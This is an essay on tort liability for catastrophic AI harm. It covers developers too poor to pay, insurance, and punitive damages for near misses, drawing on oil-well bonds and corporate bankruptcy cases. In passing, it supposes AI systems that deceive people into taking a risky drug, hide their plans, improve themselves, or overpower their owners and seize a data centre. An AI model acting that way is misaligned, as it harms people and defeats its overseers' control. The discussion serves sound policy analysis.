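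Frontier developers would find this tactic harder to use, because a small firm cannot afford to train a frontier model and many AI disasters would become apparent much sooner than a cancer does. Developers could more easily leave the riskiest uses of a model to deployers with little money. The ARCH Act would make this less attractive by keeping the developer liable for catastrophes.

Much stronger evidence comes from oil and gas producers in Texas. When a well stops producing, its owner should plug it with cement to protect the groundwater. A small producer could leave its wells unplugged, go out of business and leave the state to pay for the work. In 2001, Texas passed a law that required every producer to have a bond, usually a contract under which an insurer pays the state for any clean-up left by a bankrupt producer. Before that, most producers could pay a $100 annual fee instead.

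*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used the law to measure the effect of being able to escape liability through bankruptcy. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. Renewal dates were spread across the year based on when each firm had first applied, which had nothing to do with safety, so Boomhower could compare producers that already had to comply with similar ones that did not yet. Insurers charged according to risk, so a safe producer with five wells might pay $330 a year and a risky one $2,475.

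An earlier version of the study (Boomhower 2015, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*) found that about 6% of producers left the industry immediately, raising the exit rate about two-thirds above normal. The exit rate rose by about 12 percentage points among the smallest 40% of firms and not at all among the largest 20%. The firms that left had broken environmental rules 42% more often per well than those that stayed. Among the smallest 80% of firms, those that stayed cut their oil production by about 4%.

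Safety also improved. The share of departing producers that abandoned unplugged wells fell by about half, and blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well's pressure, fell by between 44% and 67%, depending on the method. These figures come from a weaker comparison of the years before and after the law, so something else may have contributed. But neighbouring Louisiana had no such sudden drop in blowouts. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones. This fits Shavell's model, since the large drillers could already pay.

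In the model, a company's care depends on its assets relative to the harm it could do, so a very rich AI developer may not behave like a large driller. Plugging a well costs thousands of dollars, and a blowout can cost tens of millions, which a large oil company can afford. A developer with $100 billion could not pay for a $1 trillion disaster, which puts it in the same position as a small driller that cannot pay for a blowout.

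The explanation for why Texas producers took too little care applies to AI developers better than the state's remedy, which was to require bonds. Insurers in Texas could study thousands of producers with long safety records, and a producer with more than a hundred wells needed a blanket bond of only $250,000. Most producers also stayed when the riskiest left. If a similar rule pushed out one or two frontier AI developers, it could remove much of the competition.

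Rich companies can also pass their obligations to poorer ones. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, tracks sales of hundreds of thousands of American oil and gas wells between 1992 and 2023. About 8% changed operators in a typical year, and those wells were less likely to end up plugged, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Some sales make sense because a smaller firm can run an old well more cheaply. Others may let a company that could pay for the clean-up hand the duty to one that cannot. An AI developer could do much the same by selling an ageing model to a company with few assets.

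Large corporate groups respond to limited liability too. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) studied how much subsidiaries polluted when their parent companies became less likely to pay for the clean-up. Some federal appeals courts had made it relatively easy to hold parents liable under the Superfund law, until the Supreme Court overruled them in *Bestfoods* (1998) and gave parents stronger protection. Akey and Appel compared subsidiaries in the regions where the law changed with those in regions where parents already had this protection.

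Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% among the subsidiaries whose parents gained protection. The evidence suggests that this was because the subsidiaries invested less in pollution control, not because they produced more. Sussman's commentary on the study, *Discussion* (2019), puts the fall in production-related pollution control at 15% to 17%. Akey and Appel found that the increase in emissions came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries. This fits the theory, because a subsidiary that can pay for its own clean-up does not need its parent's money.

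These findings are most relevant to an AI developer that belongs to a richer company. The parent's wealth makes the developer more careful only if a court can reach it, so a change in corporate law could matter as much as a change in AI law. But the 5% to 9% figure is a poor guide to how much a developer would cut spending on catastrophic risks. Factories release toxic chemicals routinely, and many of them must report how much, but a developer might neglect the risk of a catastrophe for years before anyone outside noticed.

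### Minimum assets or compulsory insurance?

Judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If a developer with $100 billion insured itself against $1 trillion of liability, nine-tenths of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. A government could require the insurance or allow only companies with a minimum level of assets to do the dangerous work. Shavell (2005) compared these two policies in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

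A minimum-asset rule excludes the companies with the least to lose, which would also take the least care. In the example of the $0.6 billion of safety work, requiring $120 billion in assets would exclude every developer that would decline to do the work under strict liability. The rule does not improve the behaviour of companies that already qualify, but it may lead others to raise more capital.

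It also excludes some companies that should be allowed to operate. Shavell's 1986 paper describes a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage but has an expected cost of only about $100,000. A firm willing to pay the $100,000 might not have the millions. Similarly, a $1 trillion minimum for AI could exclude a developer that was able and willing to pay for the $5 billion a year of expected harm remaining after its safety work. Shavell shows that the best minimum is therefore always lower than the full harm.

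With compulsory insurance, a company pays for the expected harm each year instead of holding the whole sum. Under the usual rule, the company's assets and insurance together must reach a required amount. Weil's proposed rule is much the same.

How insurance affects care depends on whether the insurer can tell how careful the company is. Suppose the developer with $100 billion must buy $500 billion of cover. At a 1% chance of disaster, a fair premium is $5 billion a year. If the insurer can check that the developer has done the safety work, it can lower the premium to $2.5 billion. The developer's expected loss from its own assets also falls by about $0.5 billion, so the work saves it about $3 billion, well above the $0.6 billion cost.

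If the insurer cannot check how careful the developer is, the premium stays the same whatever the developer does. A $1 trillion disaster would still bankrupt the developer, but after paying the premium it has only $95 billion left to lose. The safety work therefore saves it $0.475 billion, a little less than it would with no insurance. With cover for the full $1 trillion, the developer would have none of its own money at stake and no financial reason to take care. This weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss is called *moral hazard*.

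Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance is better than a pure minimum-asset rule if insurers can observe care and the government sets each requirement at the best level. If insurers cannot observe care, either may be better. In one of his examples, an activity has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of harm, however careful people are. It is worth 15 to some people and 5 to others, so only the first group should do it. Requiring at least 50 units of assets would keep out the second group, but also anyone in the first group with less than 50. Compulsory insurance, at a premium of 10, would keep out the second group and admit anyone in the first who could afford the premium. In another example, care matters more, and the asset rule is better because, unlike insurance, it does not weaken the incentive to take care.

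The case for compulsory insurance is somewhat stronger for companies than for individuals, because full cover will not keep a company out of a worthwhile business if it can borrow against its expected profits to pay the premium. Shavell's model assumes that insurers will sell the cover at a fair price and can always pay claims, which is a demanding assumption when the harm is $1 trillion.

Under a minimum-asset rule, companies can still move their assets out of victims' reach, and the assets can lose their value just when victims need them. A developer's shares, and perhaps its models, could become almost worthless on the day a disaster became public. A regulator that wanted $120 billion to be available afterwards would have to require safer assets, such as government bonds, or binding commitments from investors to provide the money.

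## How large a loss could today's AI developers pay?

In December 2025, Trout asked whether each of the main developers could survive a $20 billion liability. It was doubtful then that Anthropic or OpenAI could, but a year later both could probably pay that sum in cash. No developer could pay for a $1 trillion disaster.

### The $20 billion test

Trout's $20 billion figure is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, not a prediction of how much harm AI might do. The largest single policies for liability and property damage, such as those for airlines and nuclear plants, appear to cover a few billion dollars. Some companies hold several such policies, but Trout thinks none has more than $20 billion of cover in total.

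Even the whole American property and casualty insurance industry could barely pay for the worst disasters. Its combined surplus, meaning assets beyond what insurers already expect to owe, is about $1.1 trillion. A single $1 trillion claim would use up nearly all of it and leave little for other claims, such as those from hurricanes.

Trout found it extremely unlikely that a $20 billion liability would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each had annual revenue in the hundreds of billions. Smaller labs would probably fail under a liability that large. Mistral's annual revenue was about $30 million and Cohere's about $100 million, and most of what such labs owned was software, brands and the knowledge of their staff. Staff can leave for a rival after a disaster, since California does not enforce contracts that forbid it.

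Anthropic, with about $2 billion in annualized revenue, also looked judgment-proof, although it was the most likely of the start-ups to raise more money. Trout thought OpenAI's ability to pay depended on whether investors would put in more money or rush to sell. xAI looked better able to pay, partly because it might own about $4 billion worth of chips and partly because Elon Musk was worth about $374 billion. The second reason is weak, because Musk's fortune would help victims only if he chose to rescue the company or a court pierced the corporate veil.

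Trout concluded that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem, and doubted that Musk or Sam Altman would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. But that conclusion depends heavily on the size of the loss. The test is useful for estimating how much commercial insurance could add to a developer's own money, but it is a poor measure of whether the developer could pay for a catastrophe.

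### The same test a year later

Anthropic's finances have changed the most. It had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments when it filed to go public (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more cash at the end of June (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*). In November, Anthropic received another $91.6 billion from its share offering and $26 billion from a private sale of shares to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026). The total is about $240 billion, before subtracting fees and whatever it has spent since June.

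Anthropic's business no longer uses up much of that money. In the third quarter it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its accounts also show a loss of $80 billion for the first half of the year, but this was a non-cash loss from revaluing convertible notes as the company's value rose, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic could therefore pay $20 billion with about 8% of what it has.

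In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement covered about 480,000 works at roughly $3,000 each. The law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so in theory a jury could have awarded more than $70 billion. That would have bankrupted the company, which gave both sides a reason to settle. Anthropic had just raised $13 billion from investors, and the agreement let it pay in instalments. A young developer can evidently pay a bill of this size, at least when investors are still willing to fund it.

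OpenAI publishes no full accounts, so its finances are harder to judge. *OpenAI账面超千亿现金，照现在的烧钱速度还能撑多久？* (慢富生活, 2026), a machine-written article that cites the Chinese news service Cailianshe, says OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September. That is weak evidence, but the figure is plausible because OpenAI reported a $122 billion funding round in March (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

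OpenAI also expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). A $20 billion judgment would take about a fifth of its cash, or about as much as it expects to use up in six months of 2027. OpenAI would then need new investors sooner, and might have to look for them just after a disaster. It has already cut its current fundraising target to $20 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026), so a judgment of that size would use up everything the round is meant to raise.

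xAI merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February, in a deal that valued the combined business at $1.25 trillion. The merger gives victims more to collect if SpaceX itself is liable. If xAI remains a separate legal company within the group, they might have no claim on the rockets and satellites.

The large technology firms still pass the test easily. Alphabet made a net profit of about $132 billion in 2025 and Meta about $60 billion, while Microsoft made about $102 billion in the year to June 2025. A $20 billion judgment would cost any one of them about two to four months of profit. They also have large businesses, such as advertising and office software, that could keep earning money after an AI disaster.

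### From $1 billion to a million deaths

The table compares five losses with what developers have. For Alphabet, it uses net assets of about $415 billion at the end of 2025, more than Microsoft or Meta reported for the same year. For Anthropic and OpenAI, it uses only cash, $240 billion for Anthropic and $100 billion for OpenAI, because most of their other assets would be hard to sell. The table also includes a hypothetical small lab with $1 billion.

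| Loss | Alphabet | Anthropic | OpenAI | Small lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Pays easily | Pays easily | Pays easily | Pays, but has nothing left |
| $20 billion | Pays with about two months' profit | Pays with 8% of its cash | Pays with 20% of its cash | Pays at most 5% |
| $100 billion | Pays with about nine months' profit | Pays with 42% of its cash, if the business survives | Needs all of its cash | Pays at most 1% |
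| $1 trillion | Pays about 42% | Pays about 24% | Pays about 10% | Pays 0.1% |
| $13.7 trillion (a million deaths) | Pays about 3% | Pays about 2% | Pays less than 1% | Pays almost nothing |

A $20 billion insurance policy would raise the share of a $1 trillion loss that Anthropic could pay from only 24% to 26%. If the chance of tracing the harm to Anthropic were 30%, as in the earlier illustration, its expected payment without insurance would be about 7% of the loss.

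The last row uses the *value of a statistical life*, which American agencies use to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost. It measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation adopted $13.7 million as its value for 2024.

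Courts base wrongful-death damages mainly on what the survivors lost, such as the dead person's income and, in many states, companionship, rather than on the value of a statistical life. Awards vary enormously. The first federal compensation fund for victims of the September 11 attacks paid families an average of about $2 million per death, after subtracting life insurance and some other benefits. At that rate, a million deaths would cost $2 trillion, still far more than any developer could pay.

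This gap weakens deterrence even for a developer that can pay in full. If each death does $13.7 million of harm to society and the developer pays $2 million per death, it bears only about 15% of the harm. Juries sometimes award much more than $2 million, so the shortfall could be smaller.

### Why market value is not money for victims

Anthropic's share offering valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Even so, it might be unable to pay for a $1 trillion disaster by selling new shares, because its share price would probably collapse after the disaster.

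BP's shares lost more than half their value in about two months after its Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, even though its other wells kept producing. A specialist AI developer could fare worse, because the model that caused the disaster might be its main product, and governments might order the developer to switch it off. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

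Investors also won't buy new shares if their money would go straight to victims. Suppose that after a disaster, a developer owes victims $1 trillion and its business is worth $300 billion before subtracting that debt. If an investor put in $50 billion, the company would have $350 billion and still owe $1 trillion, so the new shares would be worthless. A developer can raise money by selling shares only when its debts are smaller than the value of what remains of the business. If its debts are larger, victims can at most take over the business.

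Victims would have to share whatever a developer could pay with its other creditors. Anthropic has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing power and cannot cancel 70% of that, or $441 billion, according to Tully. Kahn puts the total at up to $750 billion including leases for chips, and Mowshowitz puts it at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI told investors in July that its computing bill would be $856 billion (Stan 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). A growing company can pay such bills out of revenue, but after a disaster its revenue might fall while the bills stayed the same.

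In an American bankruptcy, lenders with collateral usually have first claim on it. Legal costs and certain wages and taxes come next. Most accident victims are ordinary unsecured creditors, as are suppliers without collateral, and these creditors generally share what is left in proportion to what they are owed. If the company has A left, victims are owed V and other unsecured creditors C, and the debts exceed the assets, the victims collect:

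A × V / (V + C)

Suppose Anthropic went bankrupt with $240 billion in cash, a $100 billion debt to victims and $441 billion in claims from suppliers. The victims would collect $240 billion × 100/541, or about $44 billion, even though the company had more than twice what it owed them in cash. The suppliers' claims would probably be smaller, because they could rent some of the computers to other customers. If that halved their claims, the victims would collect about $75 billion.

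Victims can't make up the difference by seizing data centres, because the specialist developers own so few. Anthropic spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026. OpenAI spent $46 million in a recent quarter, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). The investor newsletter Augment Pulse describes a planned deal of about $36 billion in which a separate company would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chips would belong to that company, which would have its own lenders, so Anthropic's victims would have no claim on them.

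The developer does own its models, but victims might not want anyone to buy and run one that had just caused a catastrophe.

### What companies have paid after disasters

The table leaves out future profits, which can add substantially to what a company is able to pay. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 workers and released millions of barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. By 2018 BP put the total cost at about $65 billion, including clean-up, fines and compensation. It suspended its dividend, sold tens of billions of dollars of assets, and agreed to pay a $20.8 billion settlement with the federal and state governments over many years. Victims and governments collected far more than they could have by seizing BP's cash in 2010.

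In 1998 the largest American cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. They could afford it because they raised prices and kept selling cigarettes. An AI developer could also pay a large judgment over time if its customers stayed and the government let it keep operating. Both conditions are more likely to hold after a $20 billion accident than after a disaster that turned the public against frontier AI.

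The Californian utility PG&E went bankrupt in 2019 after its power lines started a series of wildfires, including one that killed 85 people in and around the town of Paradise. PG&E faced an estimated $30 billion in wildfire claims, and its shares fell by more than 80% within about ten weeks of the Paradise fire. It left bankruptcy in 2020 after agreeing to settlements worth $25.5 billion. Of that, about $11 billion went to insurers and the investors who had bought their claims, and $1 billion went to local governments.

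The remaining $13.5 billion was for people and businesses that had suffered losses, but half of it came as PG&E shares, so how much they received depended on the share price. By 2024 the fund had paid about 70% of the value of approved claims. PG&E was also an unusually good company to collect from, because Californians still needed electricity and most couldn't buy it from anyone else, whereas Anthropic's customers could switch to OpenAI or Google.

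Asbestos victims have often done much worse. The manufacturer Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, while still profitable, because it expected many more lawsuits. Its compensation trust opened in 1988 and soon ran short of money, partly because far more people fell ill than it had planned for. The trust later cut its payments to 5.1% of a claim's value, so a victim with a $350,000 claim would get less than $18,000. Dozens of other asbestos companies have also gone bankrupt. A US government study found that their trusts had paid about $17.5 billion on more than three million claims by 2010.

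### Separating the liability from the money

A rich company can also try to put the legal claims against it into bankruptcy without going bankrupt itself. By 2021 Johnson & Johnson faced about 38,000 claims that its talc products had caused cancer. It placed the claims in a new subsidiary, using a Texas law that lets a company divide itself in two, and had the subsidiary file for bankruptcy two days later. This paused the lawsuits, although the parent company was worth more than $400 billion.

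An appeals court threw out the bankruptcy in 2023. Johnson & Johnson had promised the subsidiary up to about $61 billion, so the judges found that the subsidiary was not in financial distress. Johnson & Johnson tried again with an offer of $8.9 billion, and then a third time with a new subsidiary. Judges rejected both attempts, the second in 2025, about three and a half years after the first filing.

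The tactic can work better elsewhere. Georgia-Pacific, a profitable paper company, moved the asbestos claims against it into a subsidiary called Bestwall, which filed for bankruptcy in North Carolina in 2017. Courts there let the case go on for years, and most victims could not sue either company during that time. An AI developer could try the same thing after a disaster, even if it had built and sold the model itself. Its chances would depend partly on which court heard the case and how much money it left in the subsidiary.

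Courts can undo some transfers that cheat creditors, but this takes time and may not recover everything. The Sackler family took more than $10 billion out of Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, in the decade or so before its bankruptcy in 2019, although a large part went to taxes. Under the plan a judge approved in 2025, the family and the company would pay about $7.4 billion, with the family's payments spread over 15 years.

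### Small, foreign and open-weight developers

Small labs would still fail Trout's test. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, which might cover a $1 billion judgment but not one of $20 billion. A small lab is less likely to train the world's most capable model, but a less capable model could still help with an attack.

A foreign developer may have the money and still not pay. An American judgment has no automatic force abroad, so victims usually have to ask a court in the country where the company keeps its assets to enforce it. No general treaty requires other countries to enforce American judgments. The United States signed a 2019 convention on the subject but has not ratified it. Courts in many countries also refuse to enforce all or part of a punitive damages award.

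American victims would find it particularly hard to collect from a Chinese developer. Chinese courts have enforced a few American judgments since 2017, mostly in commercial disputes, but they have much less reason to bankrupt a leading Chinese AI company for the benefit of Americans. In 2025 Missouri won a judgment of about $24 billion against China for hoarding protective equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic. China never appeared in court and said it would not recognise the judgment. A private company lacks a state's legal immunities, so victims could more easily seize its assets in the United States, such as bank accounts or payments due from American customers.

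Open-weight developers may have few such payments to seize, because they often give their models away. Some could still pay a large judgment. Meta, for example, has released open-weight models and earns tens of billions of dollars a year in profit, so victims could collect from it as they would from any other large American company.

Liability is least likely to deter a small lab that releases a capable open-weight model. The lab has few assets to lose, and it can't recall the copies if it later discovers a danger. The copies could outlast the company, which would leave the victims of a later attack with nobody to sue.

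## Can punitive damages for near misses replace damages nobody could collect?

A court cannot take $1 trillion from a company that has $240 billion, but it might be able to charge the company earlier for running the risk. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes doing this with punitive damages (awards beyond the victim's loss). If an AI system caused a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, the developer would pay for both the accident and the risk of the disaster. The proposal extends an older argument about wrongdoers who avoid being sued.

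### Multiplying damages when wrongdoers escape

American courts usually award punitive damages to punish outrageous conduct. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argued that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award them only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Courts should then multiply damages by 1/q, where q is the probability that the injurer is held liable, so that the awards they do make compensate for the cases in which injurers escape liability.

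On this view, punitive damages shouldn't depend on how shocking the conduct was or how rich the defendant is. Calandrillo (2012) agrees that courts should award them even for unremarkable conduct if the defendant has escaped liability before, whether by design or luck. Enormous awards for merely offensive conduct can deter too much and push up prices.

The multiplier can make up for weak attribution, but it cannot make a company pay more than it has. With q at 0.3 and Anthropic's $240 billion in cash, the multiplier makes up for weak attribution fully only when the harm is $72 billion or less.

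### Hanson's formula

Weil treats bankruptcy as another way of escaping liability. An *uncollectable harm* is one so large that no court could enforce an award for it. A *near miss* is a smaller accident whose damages can be collected, but whose cause could also have produced an uncollectable harm. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking a risky drug, and some of them fall ill. A system with larger goals might have behaved well until it could do far more damage.

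The economist Robin Hanson made a similar proposal earlier, in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, its values change, and it overpowers its owners. Hanson was less worried about this than many people, but wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk was high and cost little if it was low. He expected many near misses for every such catastrophe, such as a system that tries to hide its plans and fails. Its owner would be strictly liable and would owe:

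D = (M + H) × F^k

H is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers would choose M and F. The exponent k (Hanson writes N) is the number of conditions on a list of eight that contributed to the harm. The list includes self-improvement, intentional deception, theft and careless monitoring by the owner. If M is $10 million and F is 3, the owner of a system that did $90 million of harm through deception and theft would owe $900 million, or $656 billion if all eight conditions contributed.

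Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil argues on AXRP that his formula is fairly arbitrary. It gives every condition the same weight. Many of the conditions are also matters of degree, so a jury would still have to decide whether a system was "sorta kinda self-improving".

### Weil's formula

Weil instead bases the charge on the size of the risk. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the punitive damages for one plaintiff are:

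S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected uncollectable harm from training and releasing the model, meaning its probability times its size.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total payable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause.
- EP is an *elasticity*, which measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the uncollectable risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, it is 1. If they reduce the risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
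- EA is the average elasticity for all the payable harms.

The elasticities concentrate the charge on the accidents most closely related to the disaster. Suppose half of a developer's expected payable harm comes from models that deceive people, with an elasticity of 1, and half comes from arithmetic mistakes, with an elasticity of 0.1, so the average is 0.55. For each dollar of injury, a victim of deception would receive ten times as much in punitive damages as a victim of an arithmetic mistake, but the developer's total expected charge would still be N.

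Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, so N is $1 billion. The same flaw has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $100 million accident, so CT is $10 million. If the elasticities are equal and the accident happens, the court must add punitive damages of $1 billion × ($100 million / $10 million) = $10 billion to the $100 million in compensatory damages, a ratio of 100 to 1. Before release, the developer has a 1 in 10 chance of owing that $10 billion, so it expects to pay $1 billion in punitive damages, which equals the expected harm from the disaster.

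Punitive damages for a near miss should equal the expected harm from the possible disaster, divided by the chance of the accident that led to the award. In Weil's clinical trial example, 100 people each suffer $100,000 of harm from a system that had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Each victim gets $20 million in punitive damages, for a total of $2 billion, which equals the expected harm from the disaster. That total is right only if the accident in the trial was certain to happen. If the accident had a 1 in 10 chance, the developer would have expected to pay only $200 million, so the award should be $20 billion.

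The rarer the near misses, the larger each award must be. The table keeps the $10 trillion disaster and the $100 million accident but varies the chance of the accident.

| Chance of the accident | Near misses per disaster | Punitive award needed | Ratio to compensation | Share a developer with $240 billion could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | $10 billion | 100 to 1 | All |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | $100 billion | 1,000 to 1 | All |
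| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | $1 trillion | 10,000 to 1 | About 24% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | $10 trillion | 100,000 to 1 | About 2% |

Weil likewise argues, in general terms, that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but that 10 would probably be too few. Covering a $10 trillion disaster would take at least 42 near misses if the developer had $240 billion, and 10,000 if it were a small lab with $1 billion. Weak attribution raises these numbers further. If victims had only a 30% chance of proving their case after a near miss, the award in the first row would have to be $33 billion.

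### Malice, ratios and strangers

American law generally allows punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove either in AI cases and wants to drop the requirement. Courts have not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's argument in the almost thirty years since it was published. Weil suggests on AXRP that this is partly because many people think punitive damages should express society's disapproval, and disapproval makes little sense if the defendant was careful.

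Recklessness may be easier to prove than Weil expects. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended releasing a dangerous model by saying that it could not reduce the danger. But a jury applying the ordinary rules would judge how badly the developer behaved, and might choose a sum far from the one in Weil's formula.

The US Constitution is a harder obstacle. States have broad discretion over punitive damages, but the Due Process Clause bars "grossly excessive" awards (Congressional Research Service, 2007). In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a man whose new car had been secretly repainted won $4,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court struck down the punitive award and told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to the actual or potential harm, and the penalties for similar misconduct.

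The U.S. Supreme Court tightened the limits in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a case about an insurer's treatment of its own customers (reprinted in Oregon State University's *Substantive Due Process*). The Court found a punitive award of $145 million excessive when compensation was $1 million, and said that few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process.

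At a ratio of 9 to 1, the $100 million accident could bring only $900 million in punitive damages, or 9% of the $10 billion that Weil's formula requires. The full amount would fit within the limit only if the accident did at least $1.1 billion of harm. The clinical trial would bring at most $90 million instead of $2 billion.

Some precedents are more favourable to Weil. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp. et al* (1993), an energy company made a bad-faith claim to another company's oil and gas rights. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the scheme could have done much more damage. Shernoff's *Punishing Patterns of Misconduct* quotes an illustration from the case, in which a man fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. Weil's argument about near misses is much the same. But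 the gunman and the energy company behaved outrageously, while a developer in a near miss might have been careful.

The most difficult precedent for this proposal is *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), a suit by a smoker's widow. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, because the defendant cannot defend itself against their claims. According to an analysis on JD Supra, a jury may consider only potential harm to the plaintiff.

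Almost all the victims of an AI catastrophe would have had no part in the earlier lawsuit. Suppose the $10 trillion disaster would hurt 10 million people equally, including the 1,000 victims of the near miss. Those 1,000 would bear 0.01% of the harm, so if the court let the jury count only their share of the risk, the punitive award would fall from $10 billion to $1 million. A court might allow more if it considered what the plaintiffs could have lost without discounting for how unlikely the disaster was.

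Weil could reply that Williams concerned people who had actually been injured, whereas a developer can contest the size of an unrealised risk at trial. The award in Williams, about 97 times the compensation, also survived in the end. Weil suggested on AXRP that a statute could give companies advance warning, which would address the Court's concern about fair notice but would not clearly address the objection about strangers.

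A statute could also decide who gets the punitive damages. Weil would put part of them into an AI safety fund, which would avoid giving $20 million to someone with a $100,000 injury. But this could encourage victims to settle for less. If a $10 billion award were certain and half of it would go to the fund, the victims would be better off accepting any settlement over $5 billion, and the fund might receive nothing.

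### Asking a jury to estimate the risk

To calculate N, a jury would need the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Weil proposes estimating it from model evaluations. For each way a catastrophe could occur, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the model was capable of causing it, and another would estimate the chance that a capable model would do so. If these were 10% and 0.1%, the combined chance would be 1 in 10,000. Adding up the expected harm from each pathway would give a minimum for N, since the experts might have missed some pathways.

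The jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before release. Experts could use the accident to decide which dangers to investigate, but they should not raise their risk estimates merely because it happened.

Even honest experts could disagree widely about the chance of the disaster. In the worked example, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 would lead to an award of $10 billion, while an estimate of 1 in a million would lead to $100 million. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, predicts that courts' estimates would be improvised, vary greatly, and leave out much of the available information.

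Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk needs some estimate of how large the risk is, and that a regulator has to make one before any system has failed. That is a good answer to anyone who prefers regulation because juries are ignorant. But Weil's point that juries need to be right only on average fails if the developer can't pay the largest awards. Suppose the right award is $100 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $20 billion or $180 billion. A developer with $120 billion would pay either $20 billion or $120 billion, for an average of only $70 billion.

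On AXRP, Weil points out that wrongful-death damages mainly cover what the survivors lost, so under a literal reading of the law, the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero. Weil doubts that a court would read the law that way, but suggests that states change their statutes to count the value of the lives themselves.

The proposal could also discourage developers from testing their models. Ramakrishnan warns that liability already gives companies reasons not to investigate risks, because evidence that they knew of a danger can expose them to punitive damages. Under Weil's formula, a developer's own evaluations could be the best evidence that N was large. Weil would also hold developers responsible for what they should have known, which weakens the incentive to avoid testing, but a jury would struggle to estimate what the missing tests would have shown.

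### Disasters without warning

Near-miss damages do little if a disaster is likely to happen before any near miss. An AI system might hide its aims until it could succeed, or a terrorist's first engineered pathogen might work. Weil concedes that the proposal would not reduce such risks.

Weil still expects some warnings. A system with narrow or short-term goals might not try to avoid getting caught, and one that tried to seize control might fail. Even if a particular model gave no warning, a slightly different version might. Weil adds on AXRP that such accidents don't need to happen to deter developers, as long as developers think they probably will. Ideally, fear of the damages would make developers so careful that no court had to award them. Weil is unsure how often dangerous systems would give a warning.

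A near miss also has to injure somebody before a court can award punitive damages, because without an injury there is normally no tort claim. An incident like the one in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, which the institute says did no harm, could reveal a serious danger but would normally lead to no punitive damages. The proposal would therefore miss some of the most useful warnings, including those that developers find in their own tests.

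### Preventing the accident but not the disaster

A developer might respond to near-miss damages by preventing small accidents without reducing the larger danger. For example, it could add a filter that stopped a model from committing petty fraud but did not change what the model would do if it could seize control of a data centre.

Weil's formula partly guards against this because it divides by CT. Suppose the filter halves the chance of the $100 million accident, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20, but leaves the risk of disaster unchanged. The punitive award doubles to $20 billion, so the developer still expects to pay $1 billion in punitive damages and saves only $5 million in expected compensation. Halving the risk of disaster instead would save it $500 million.

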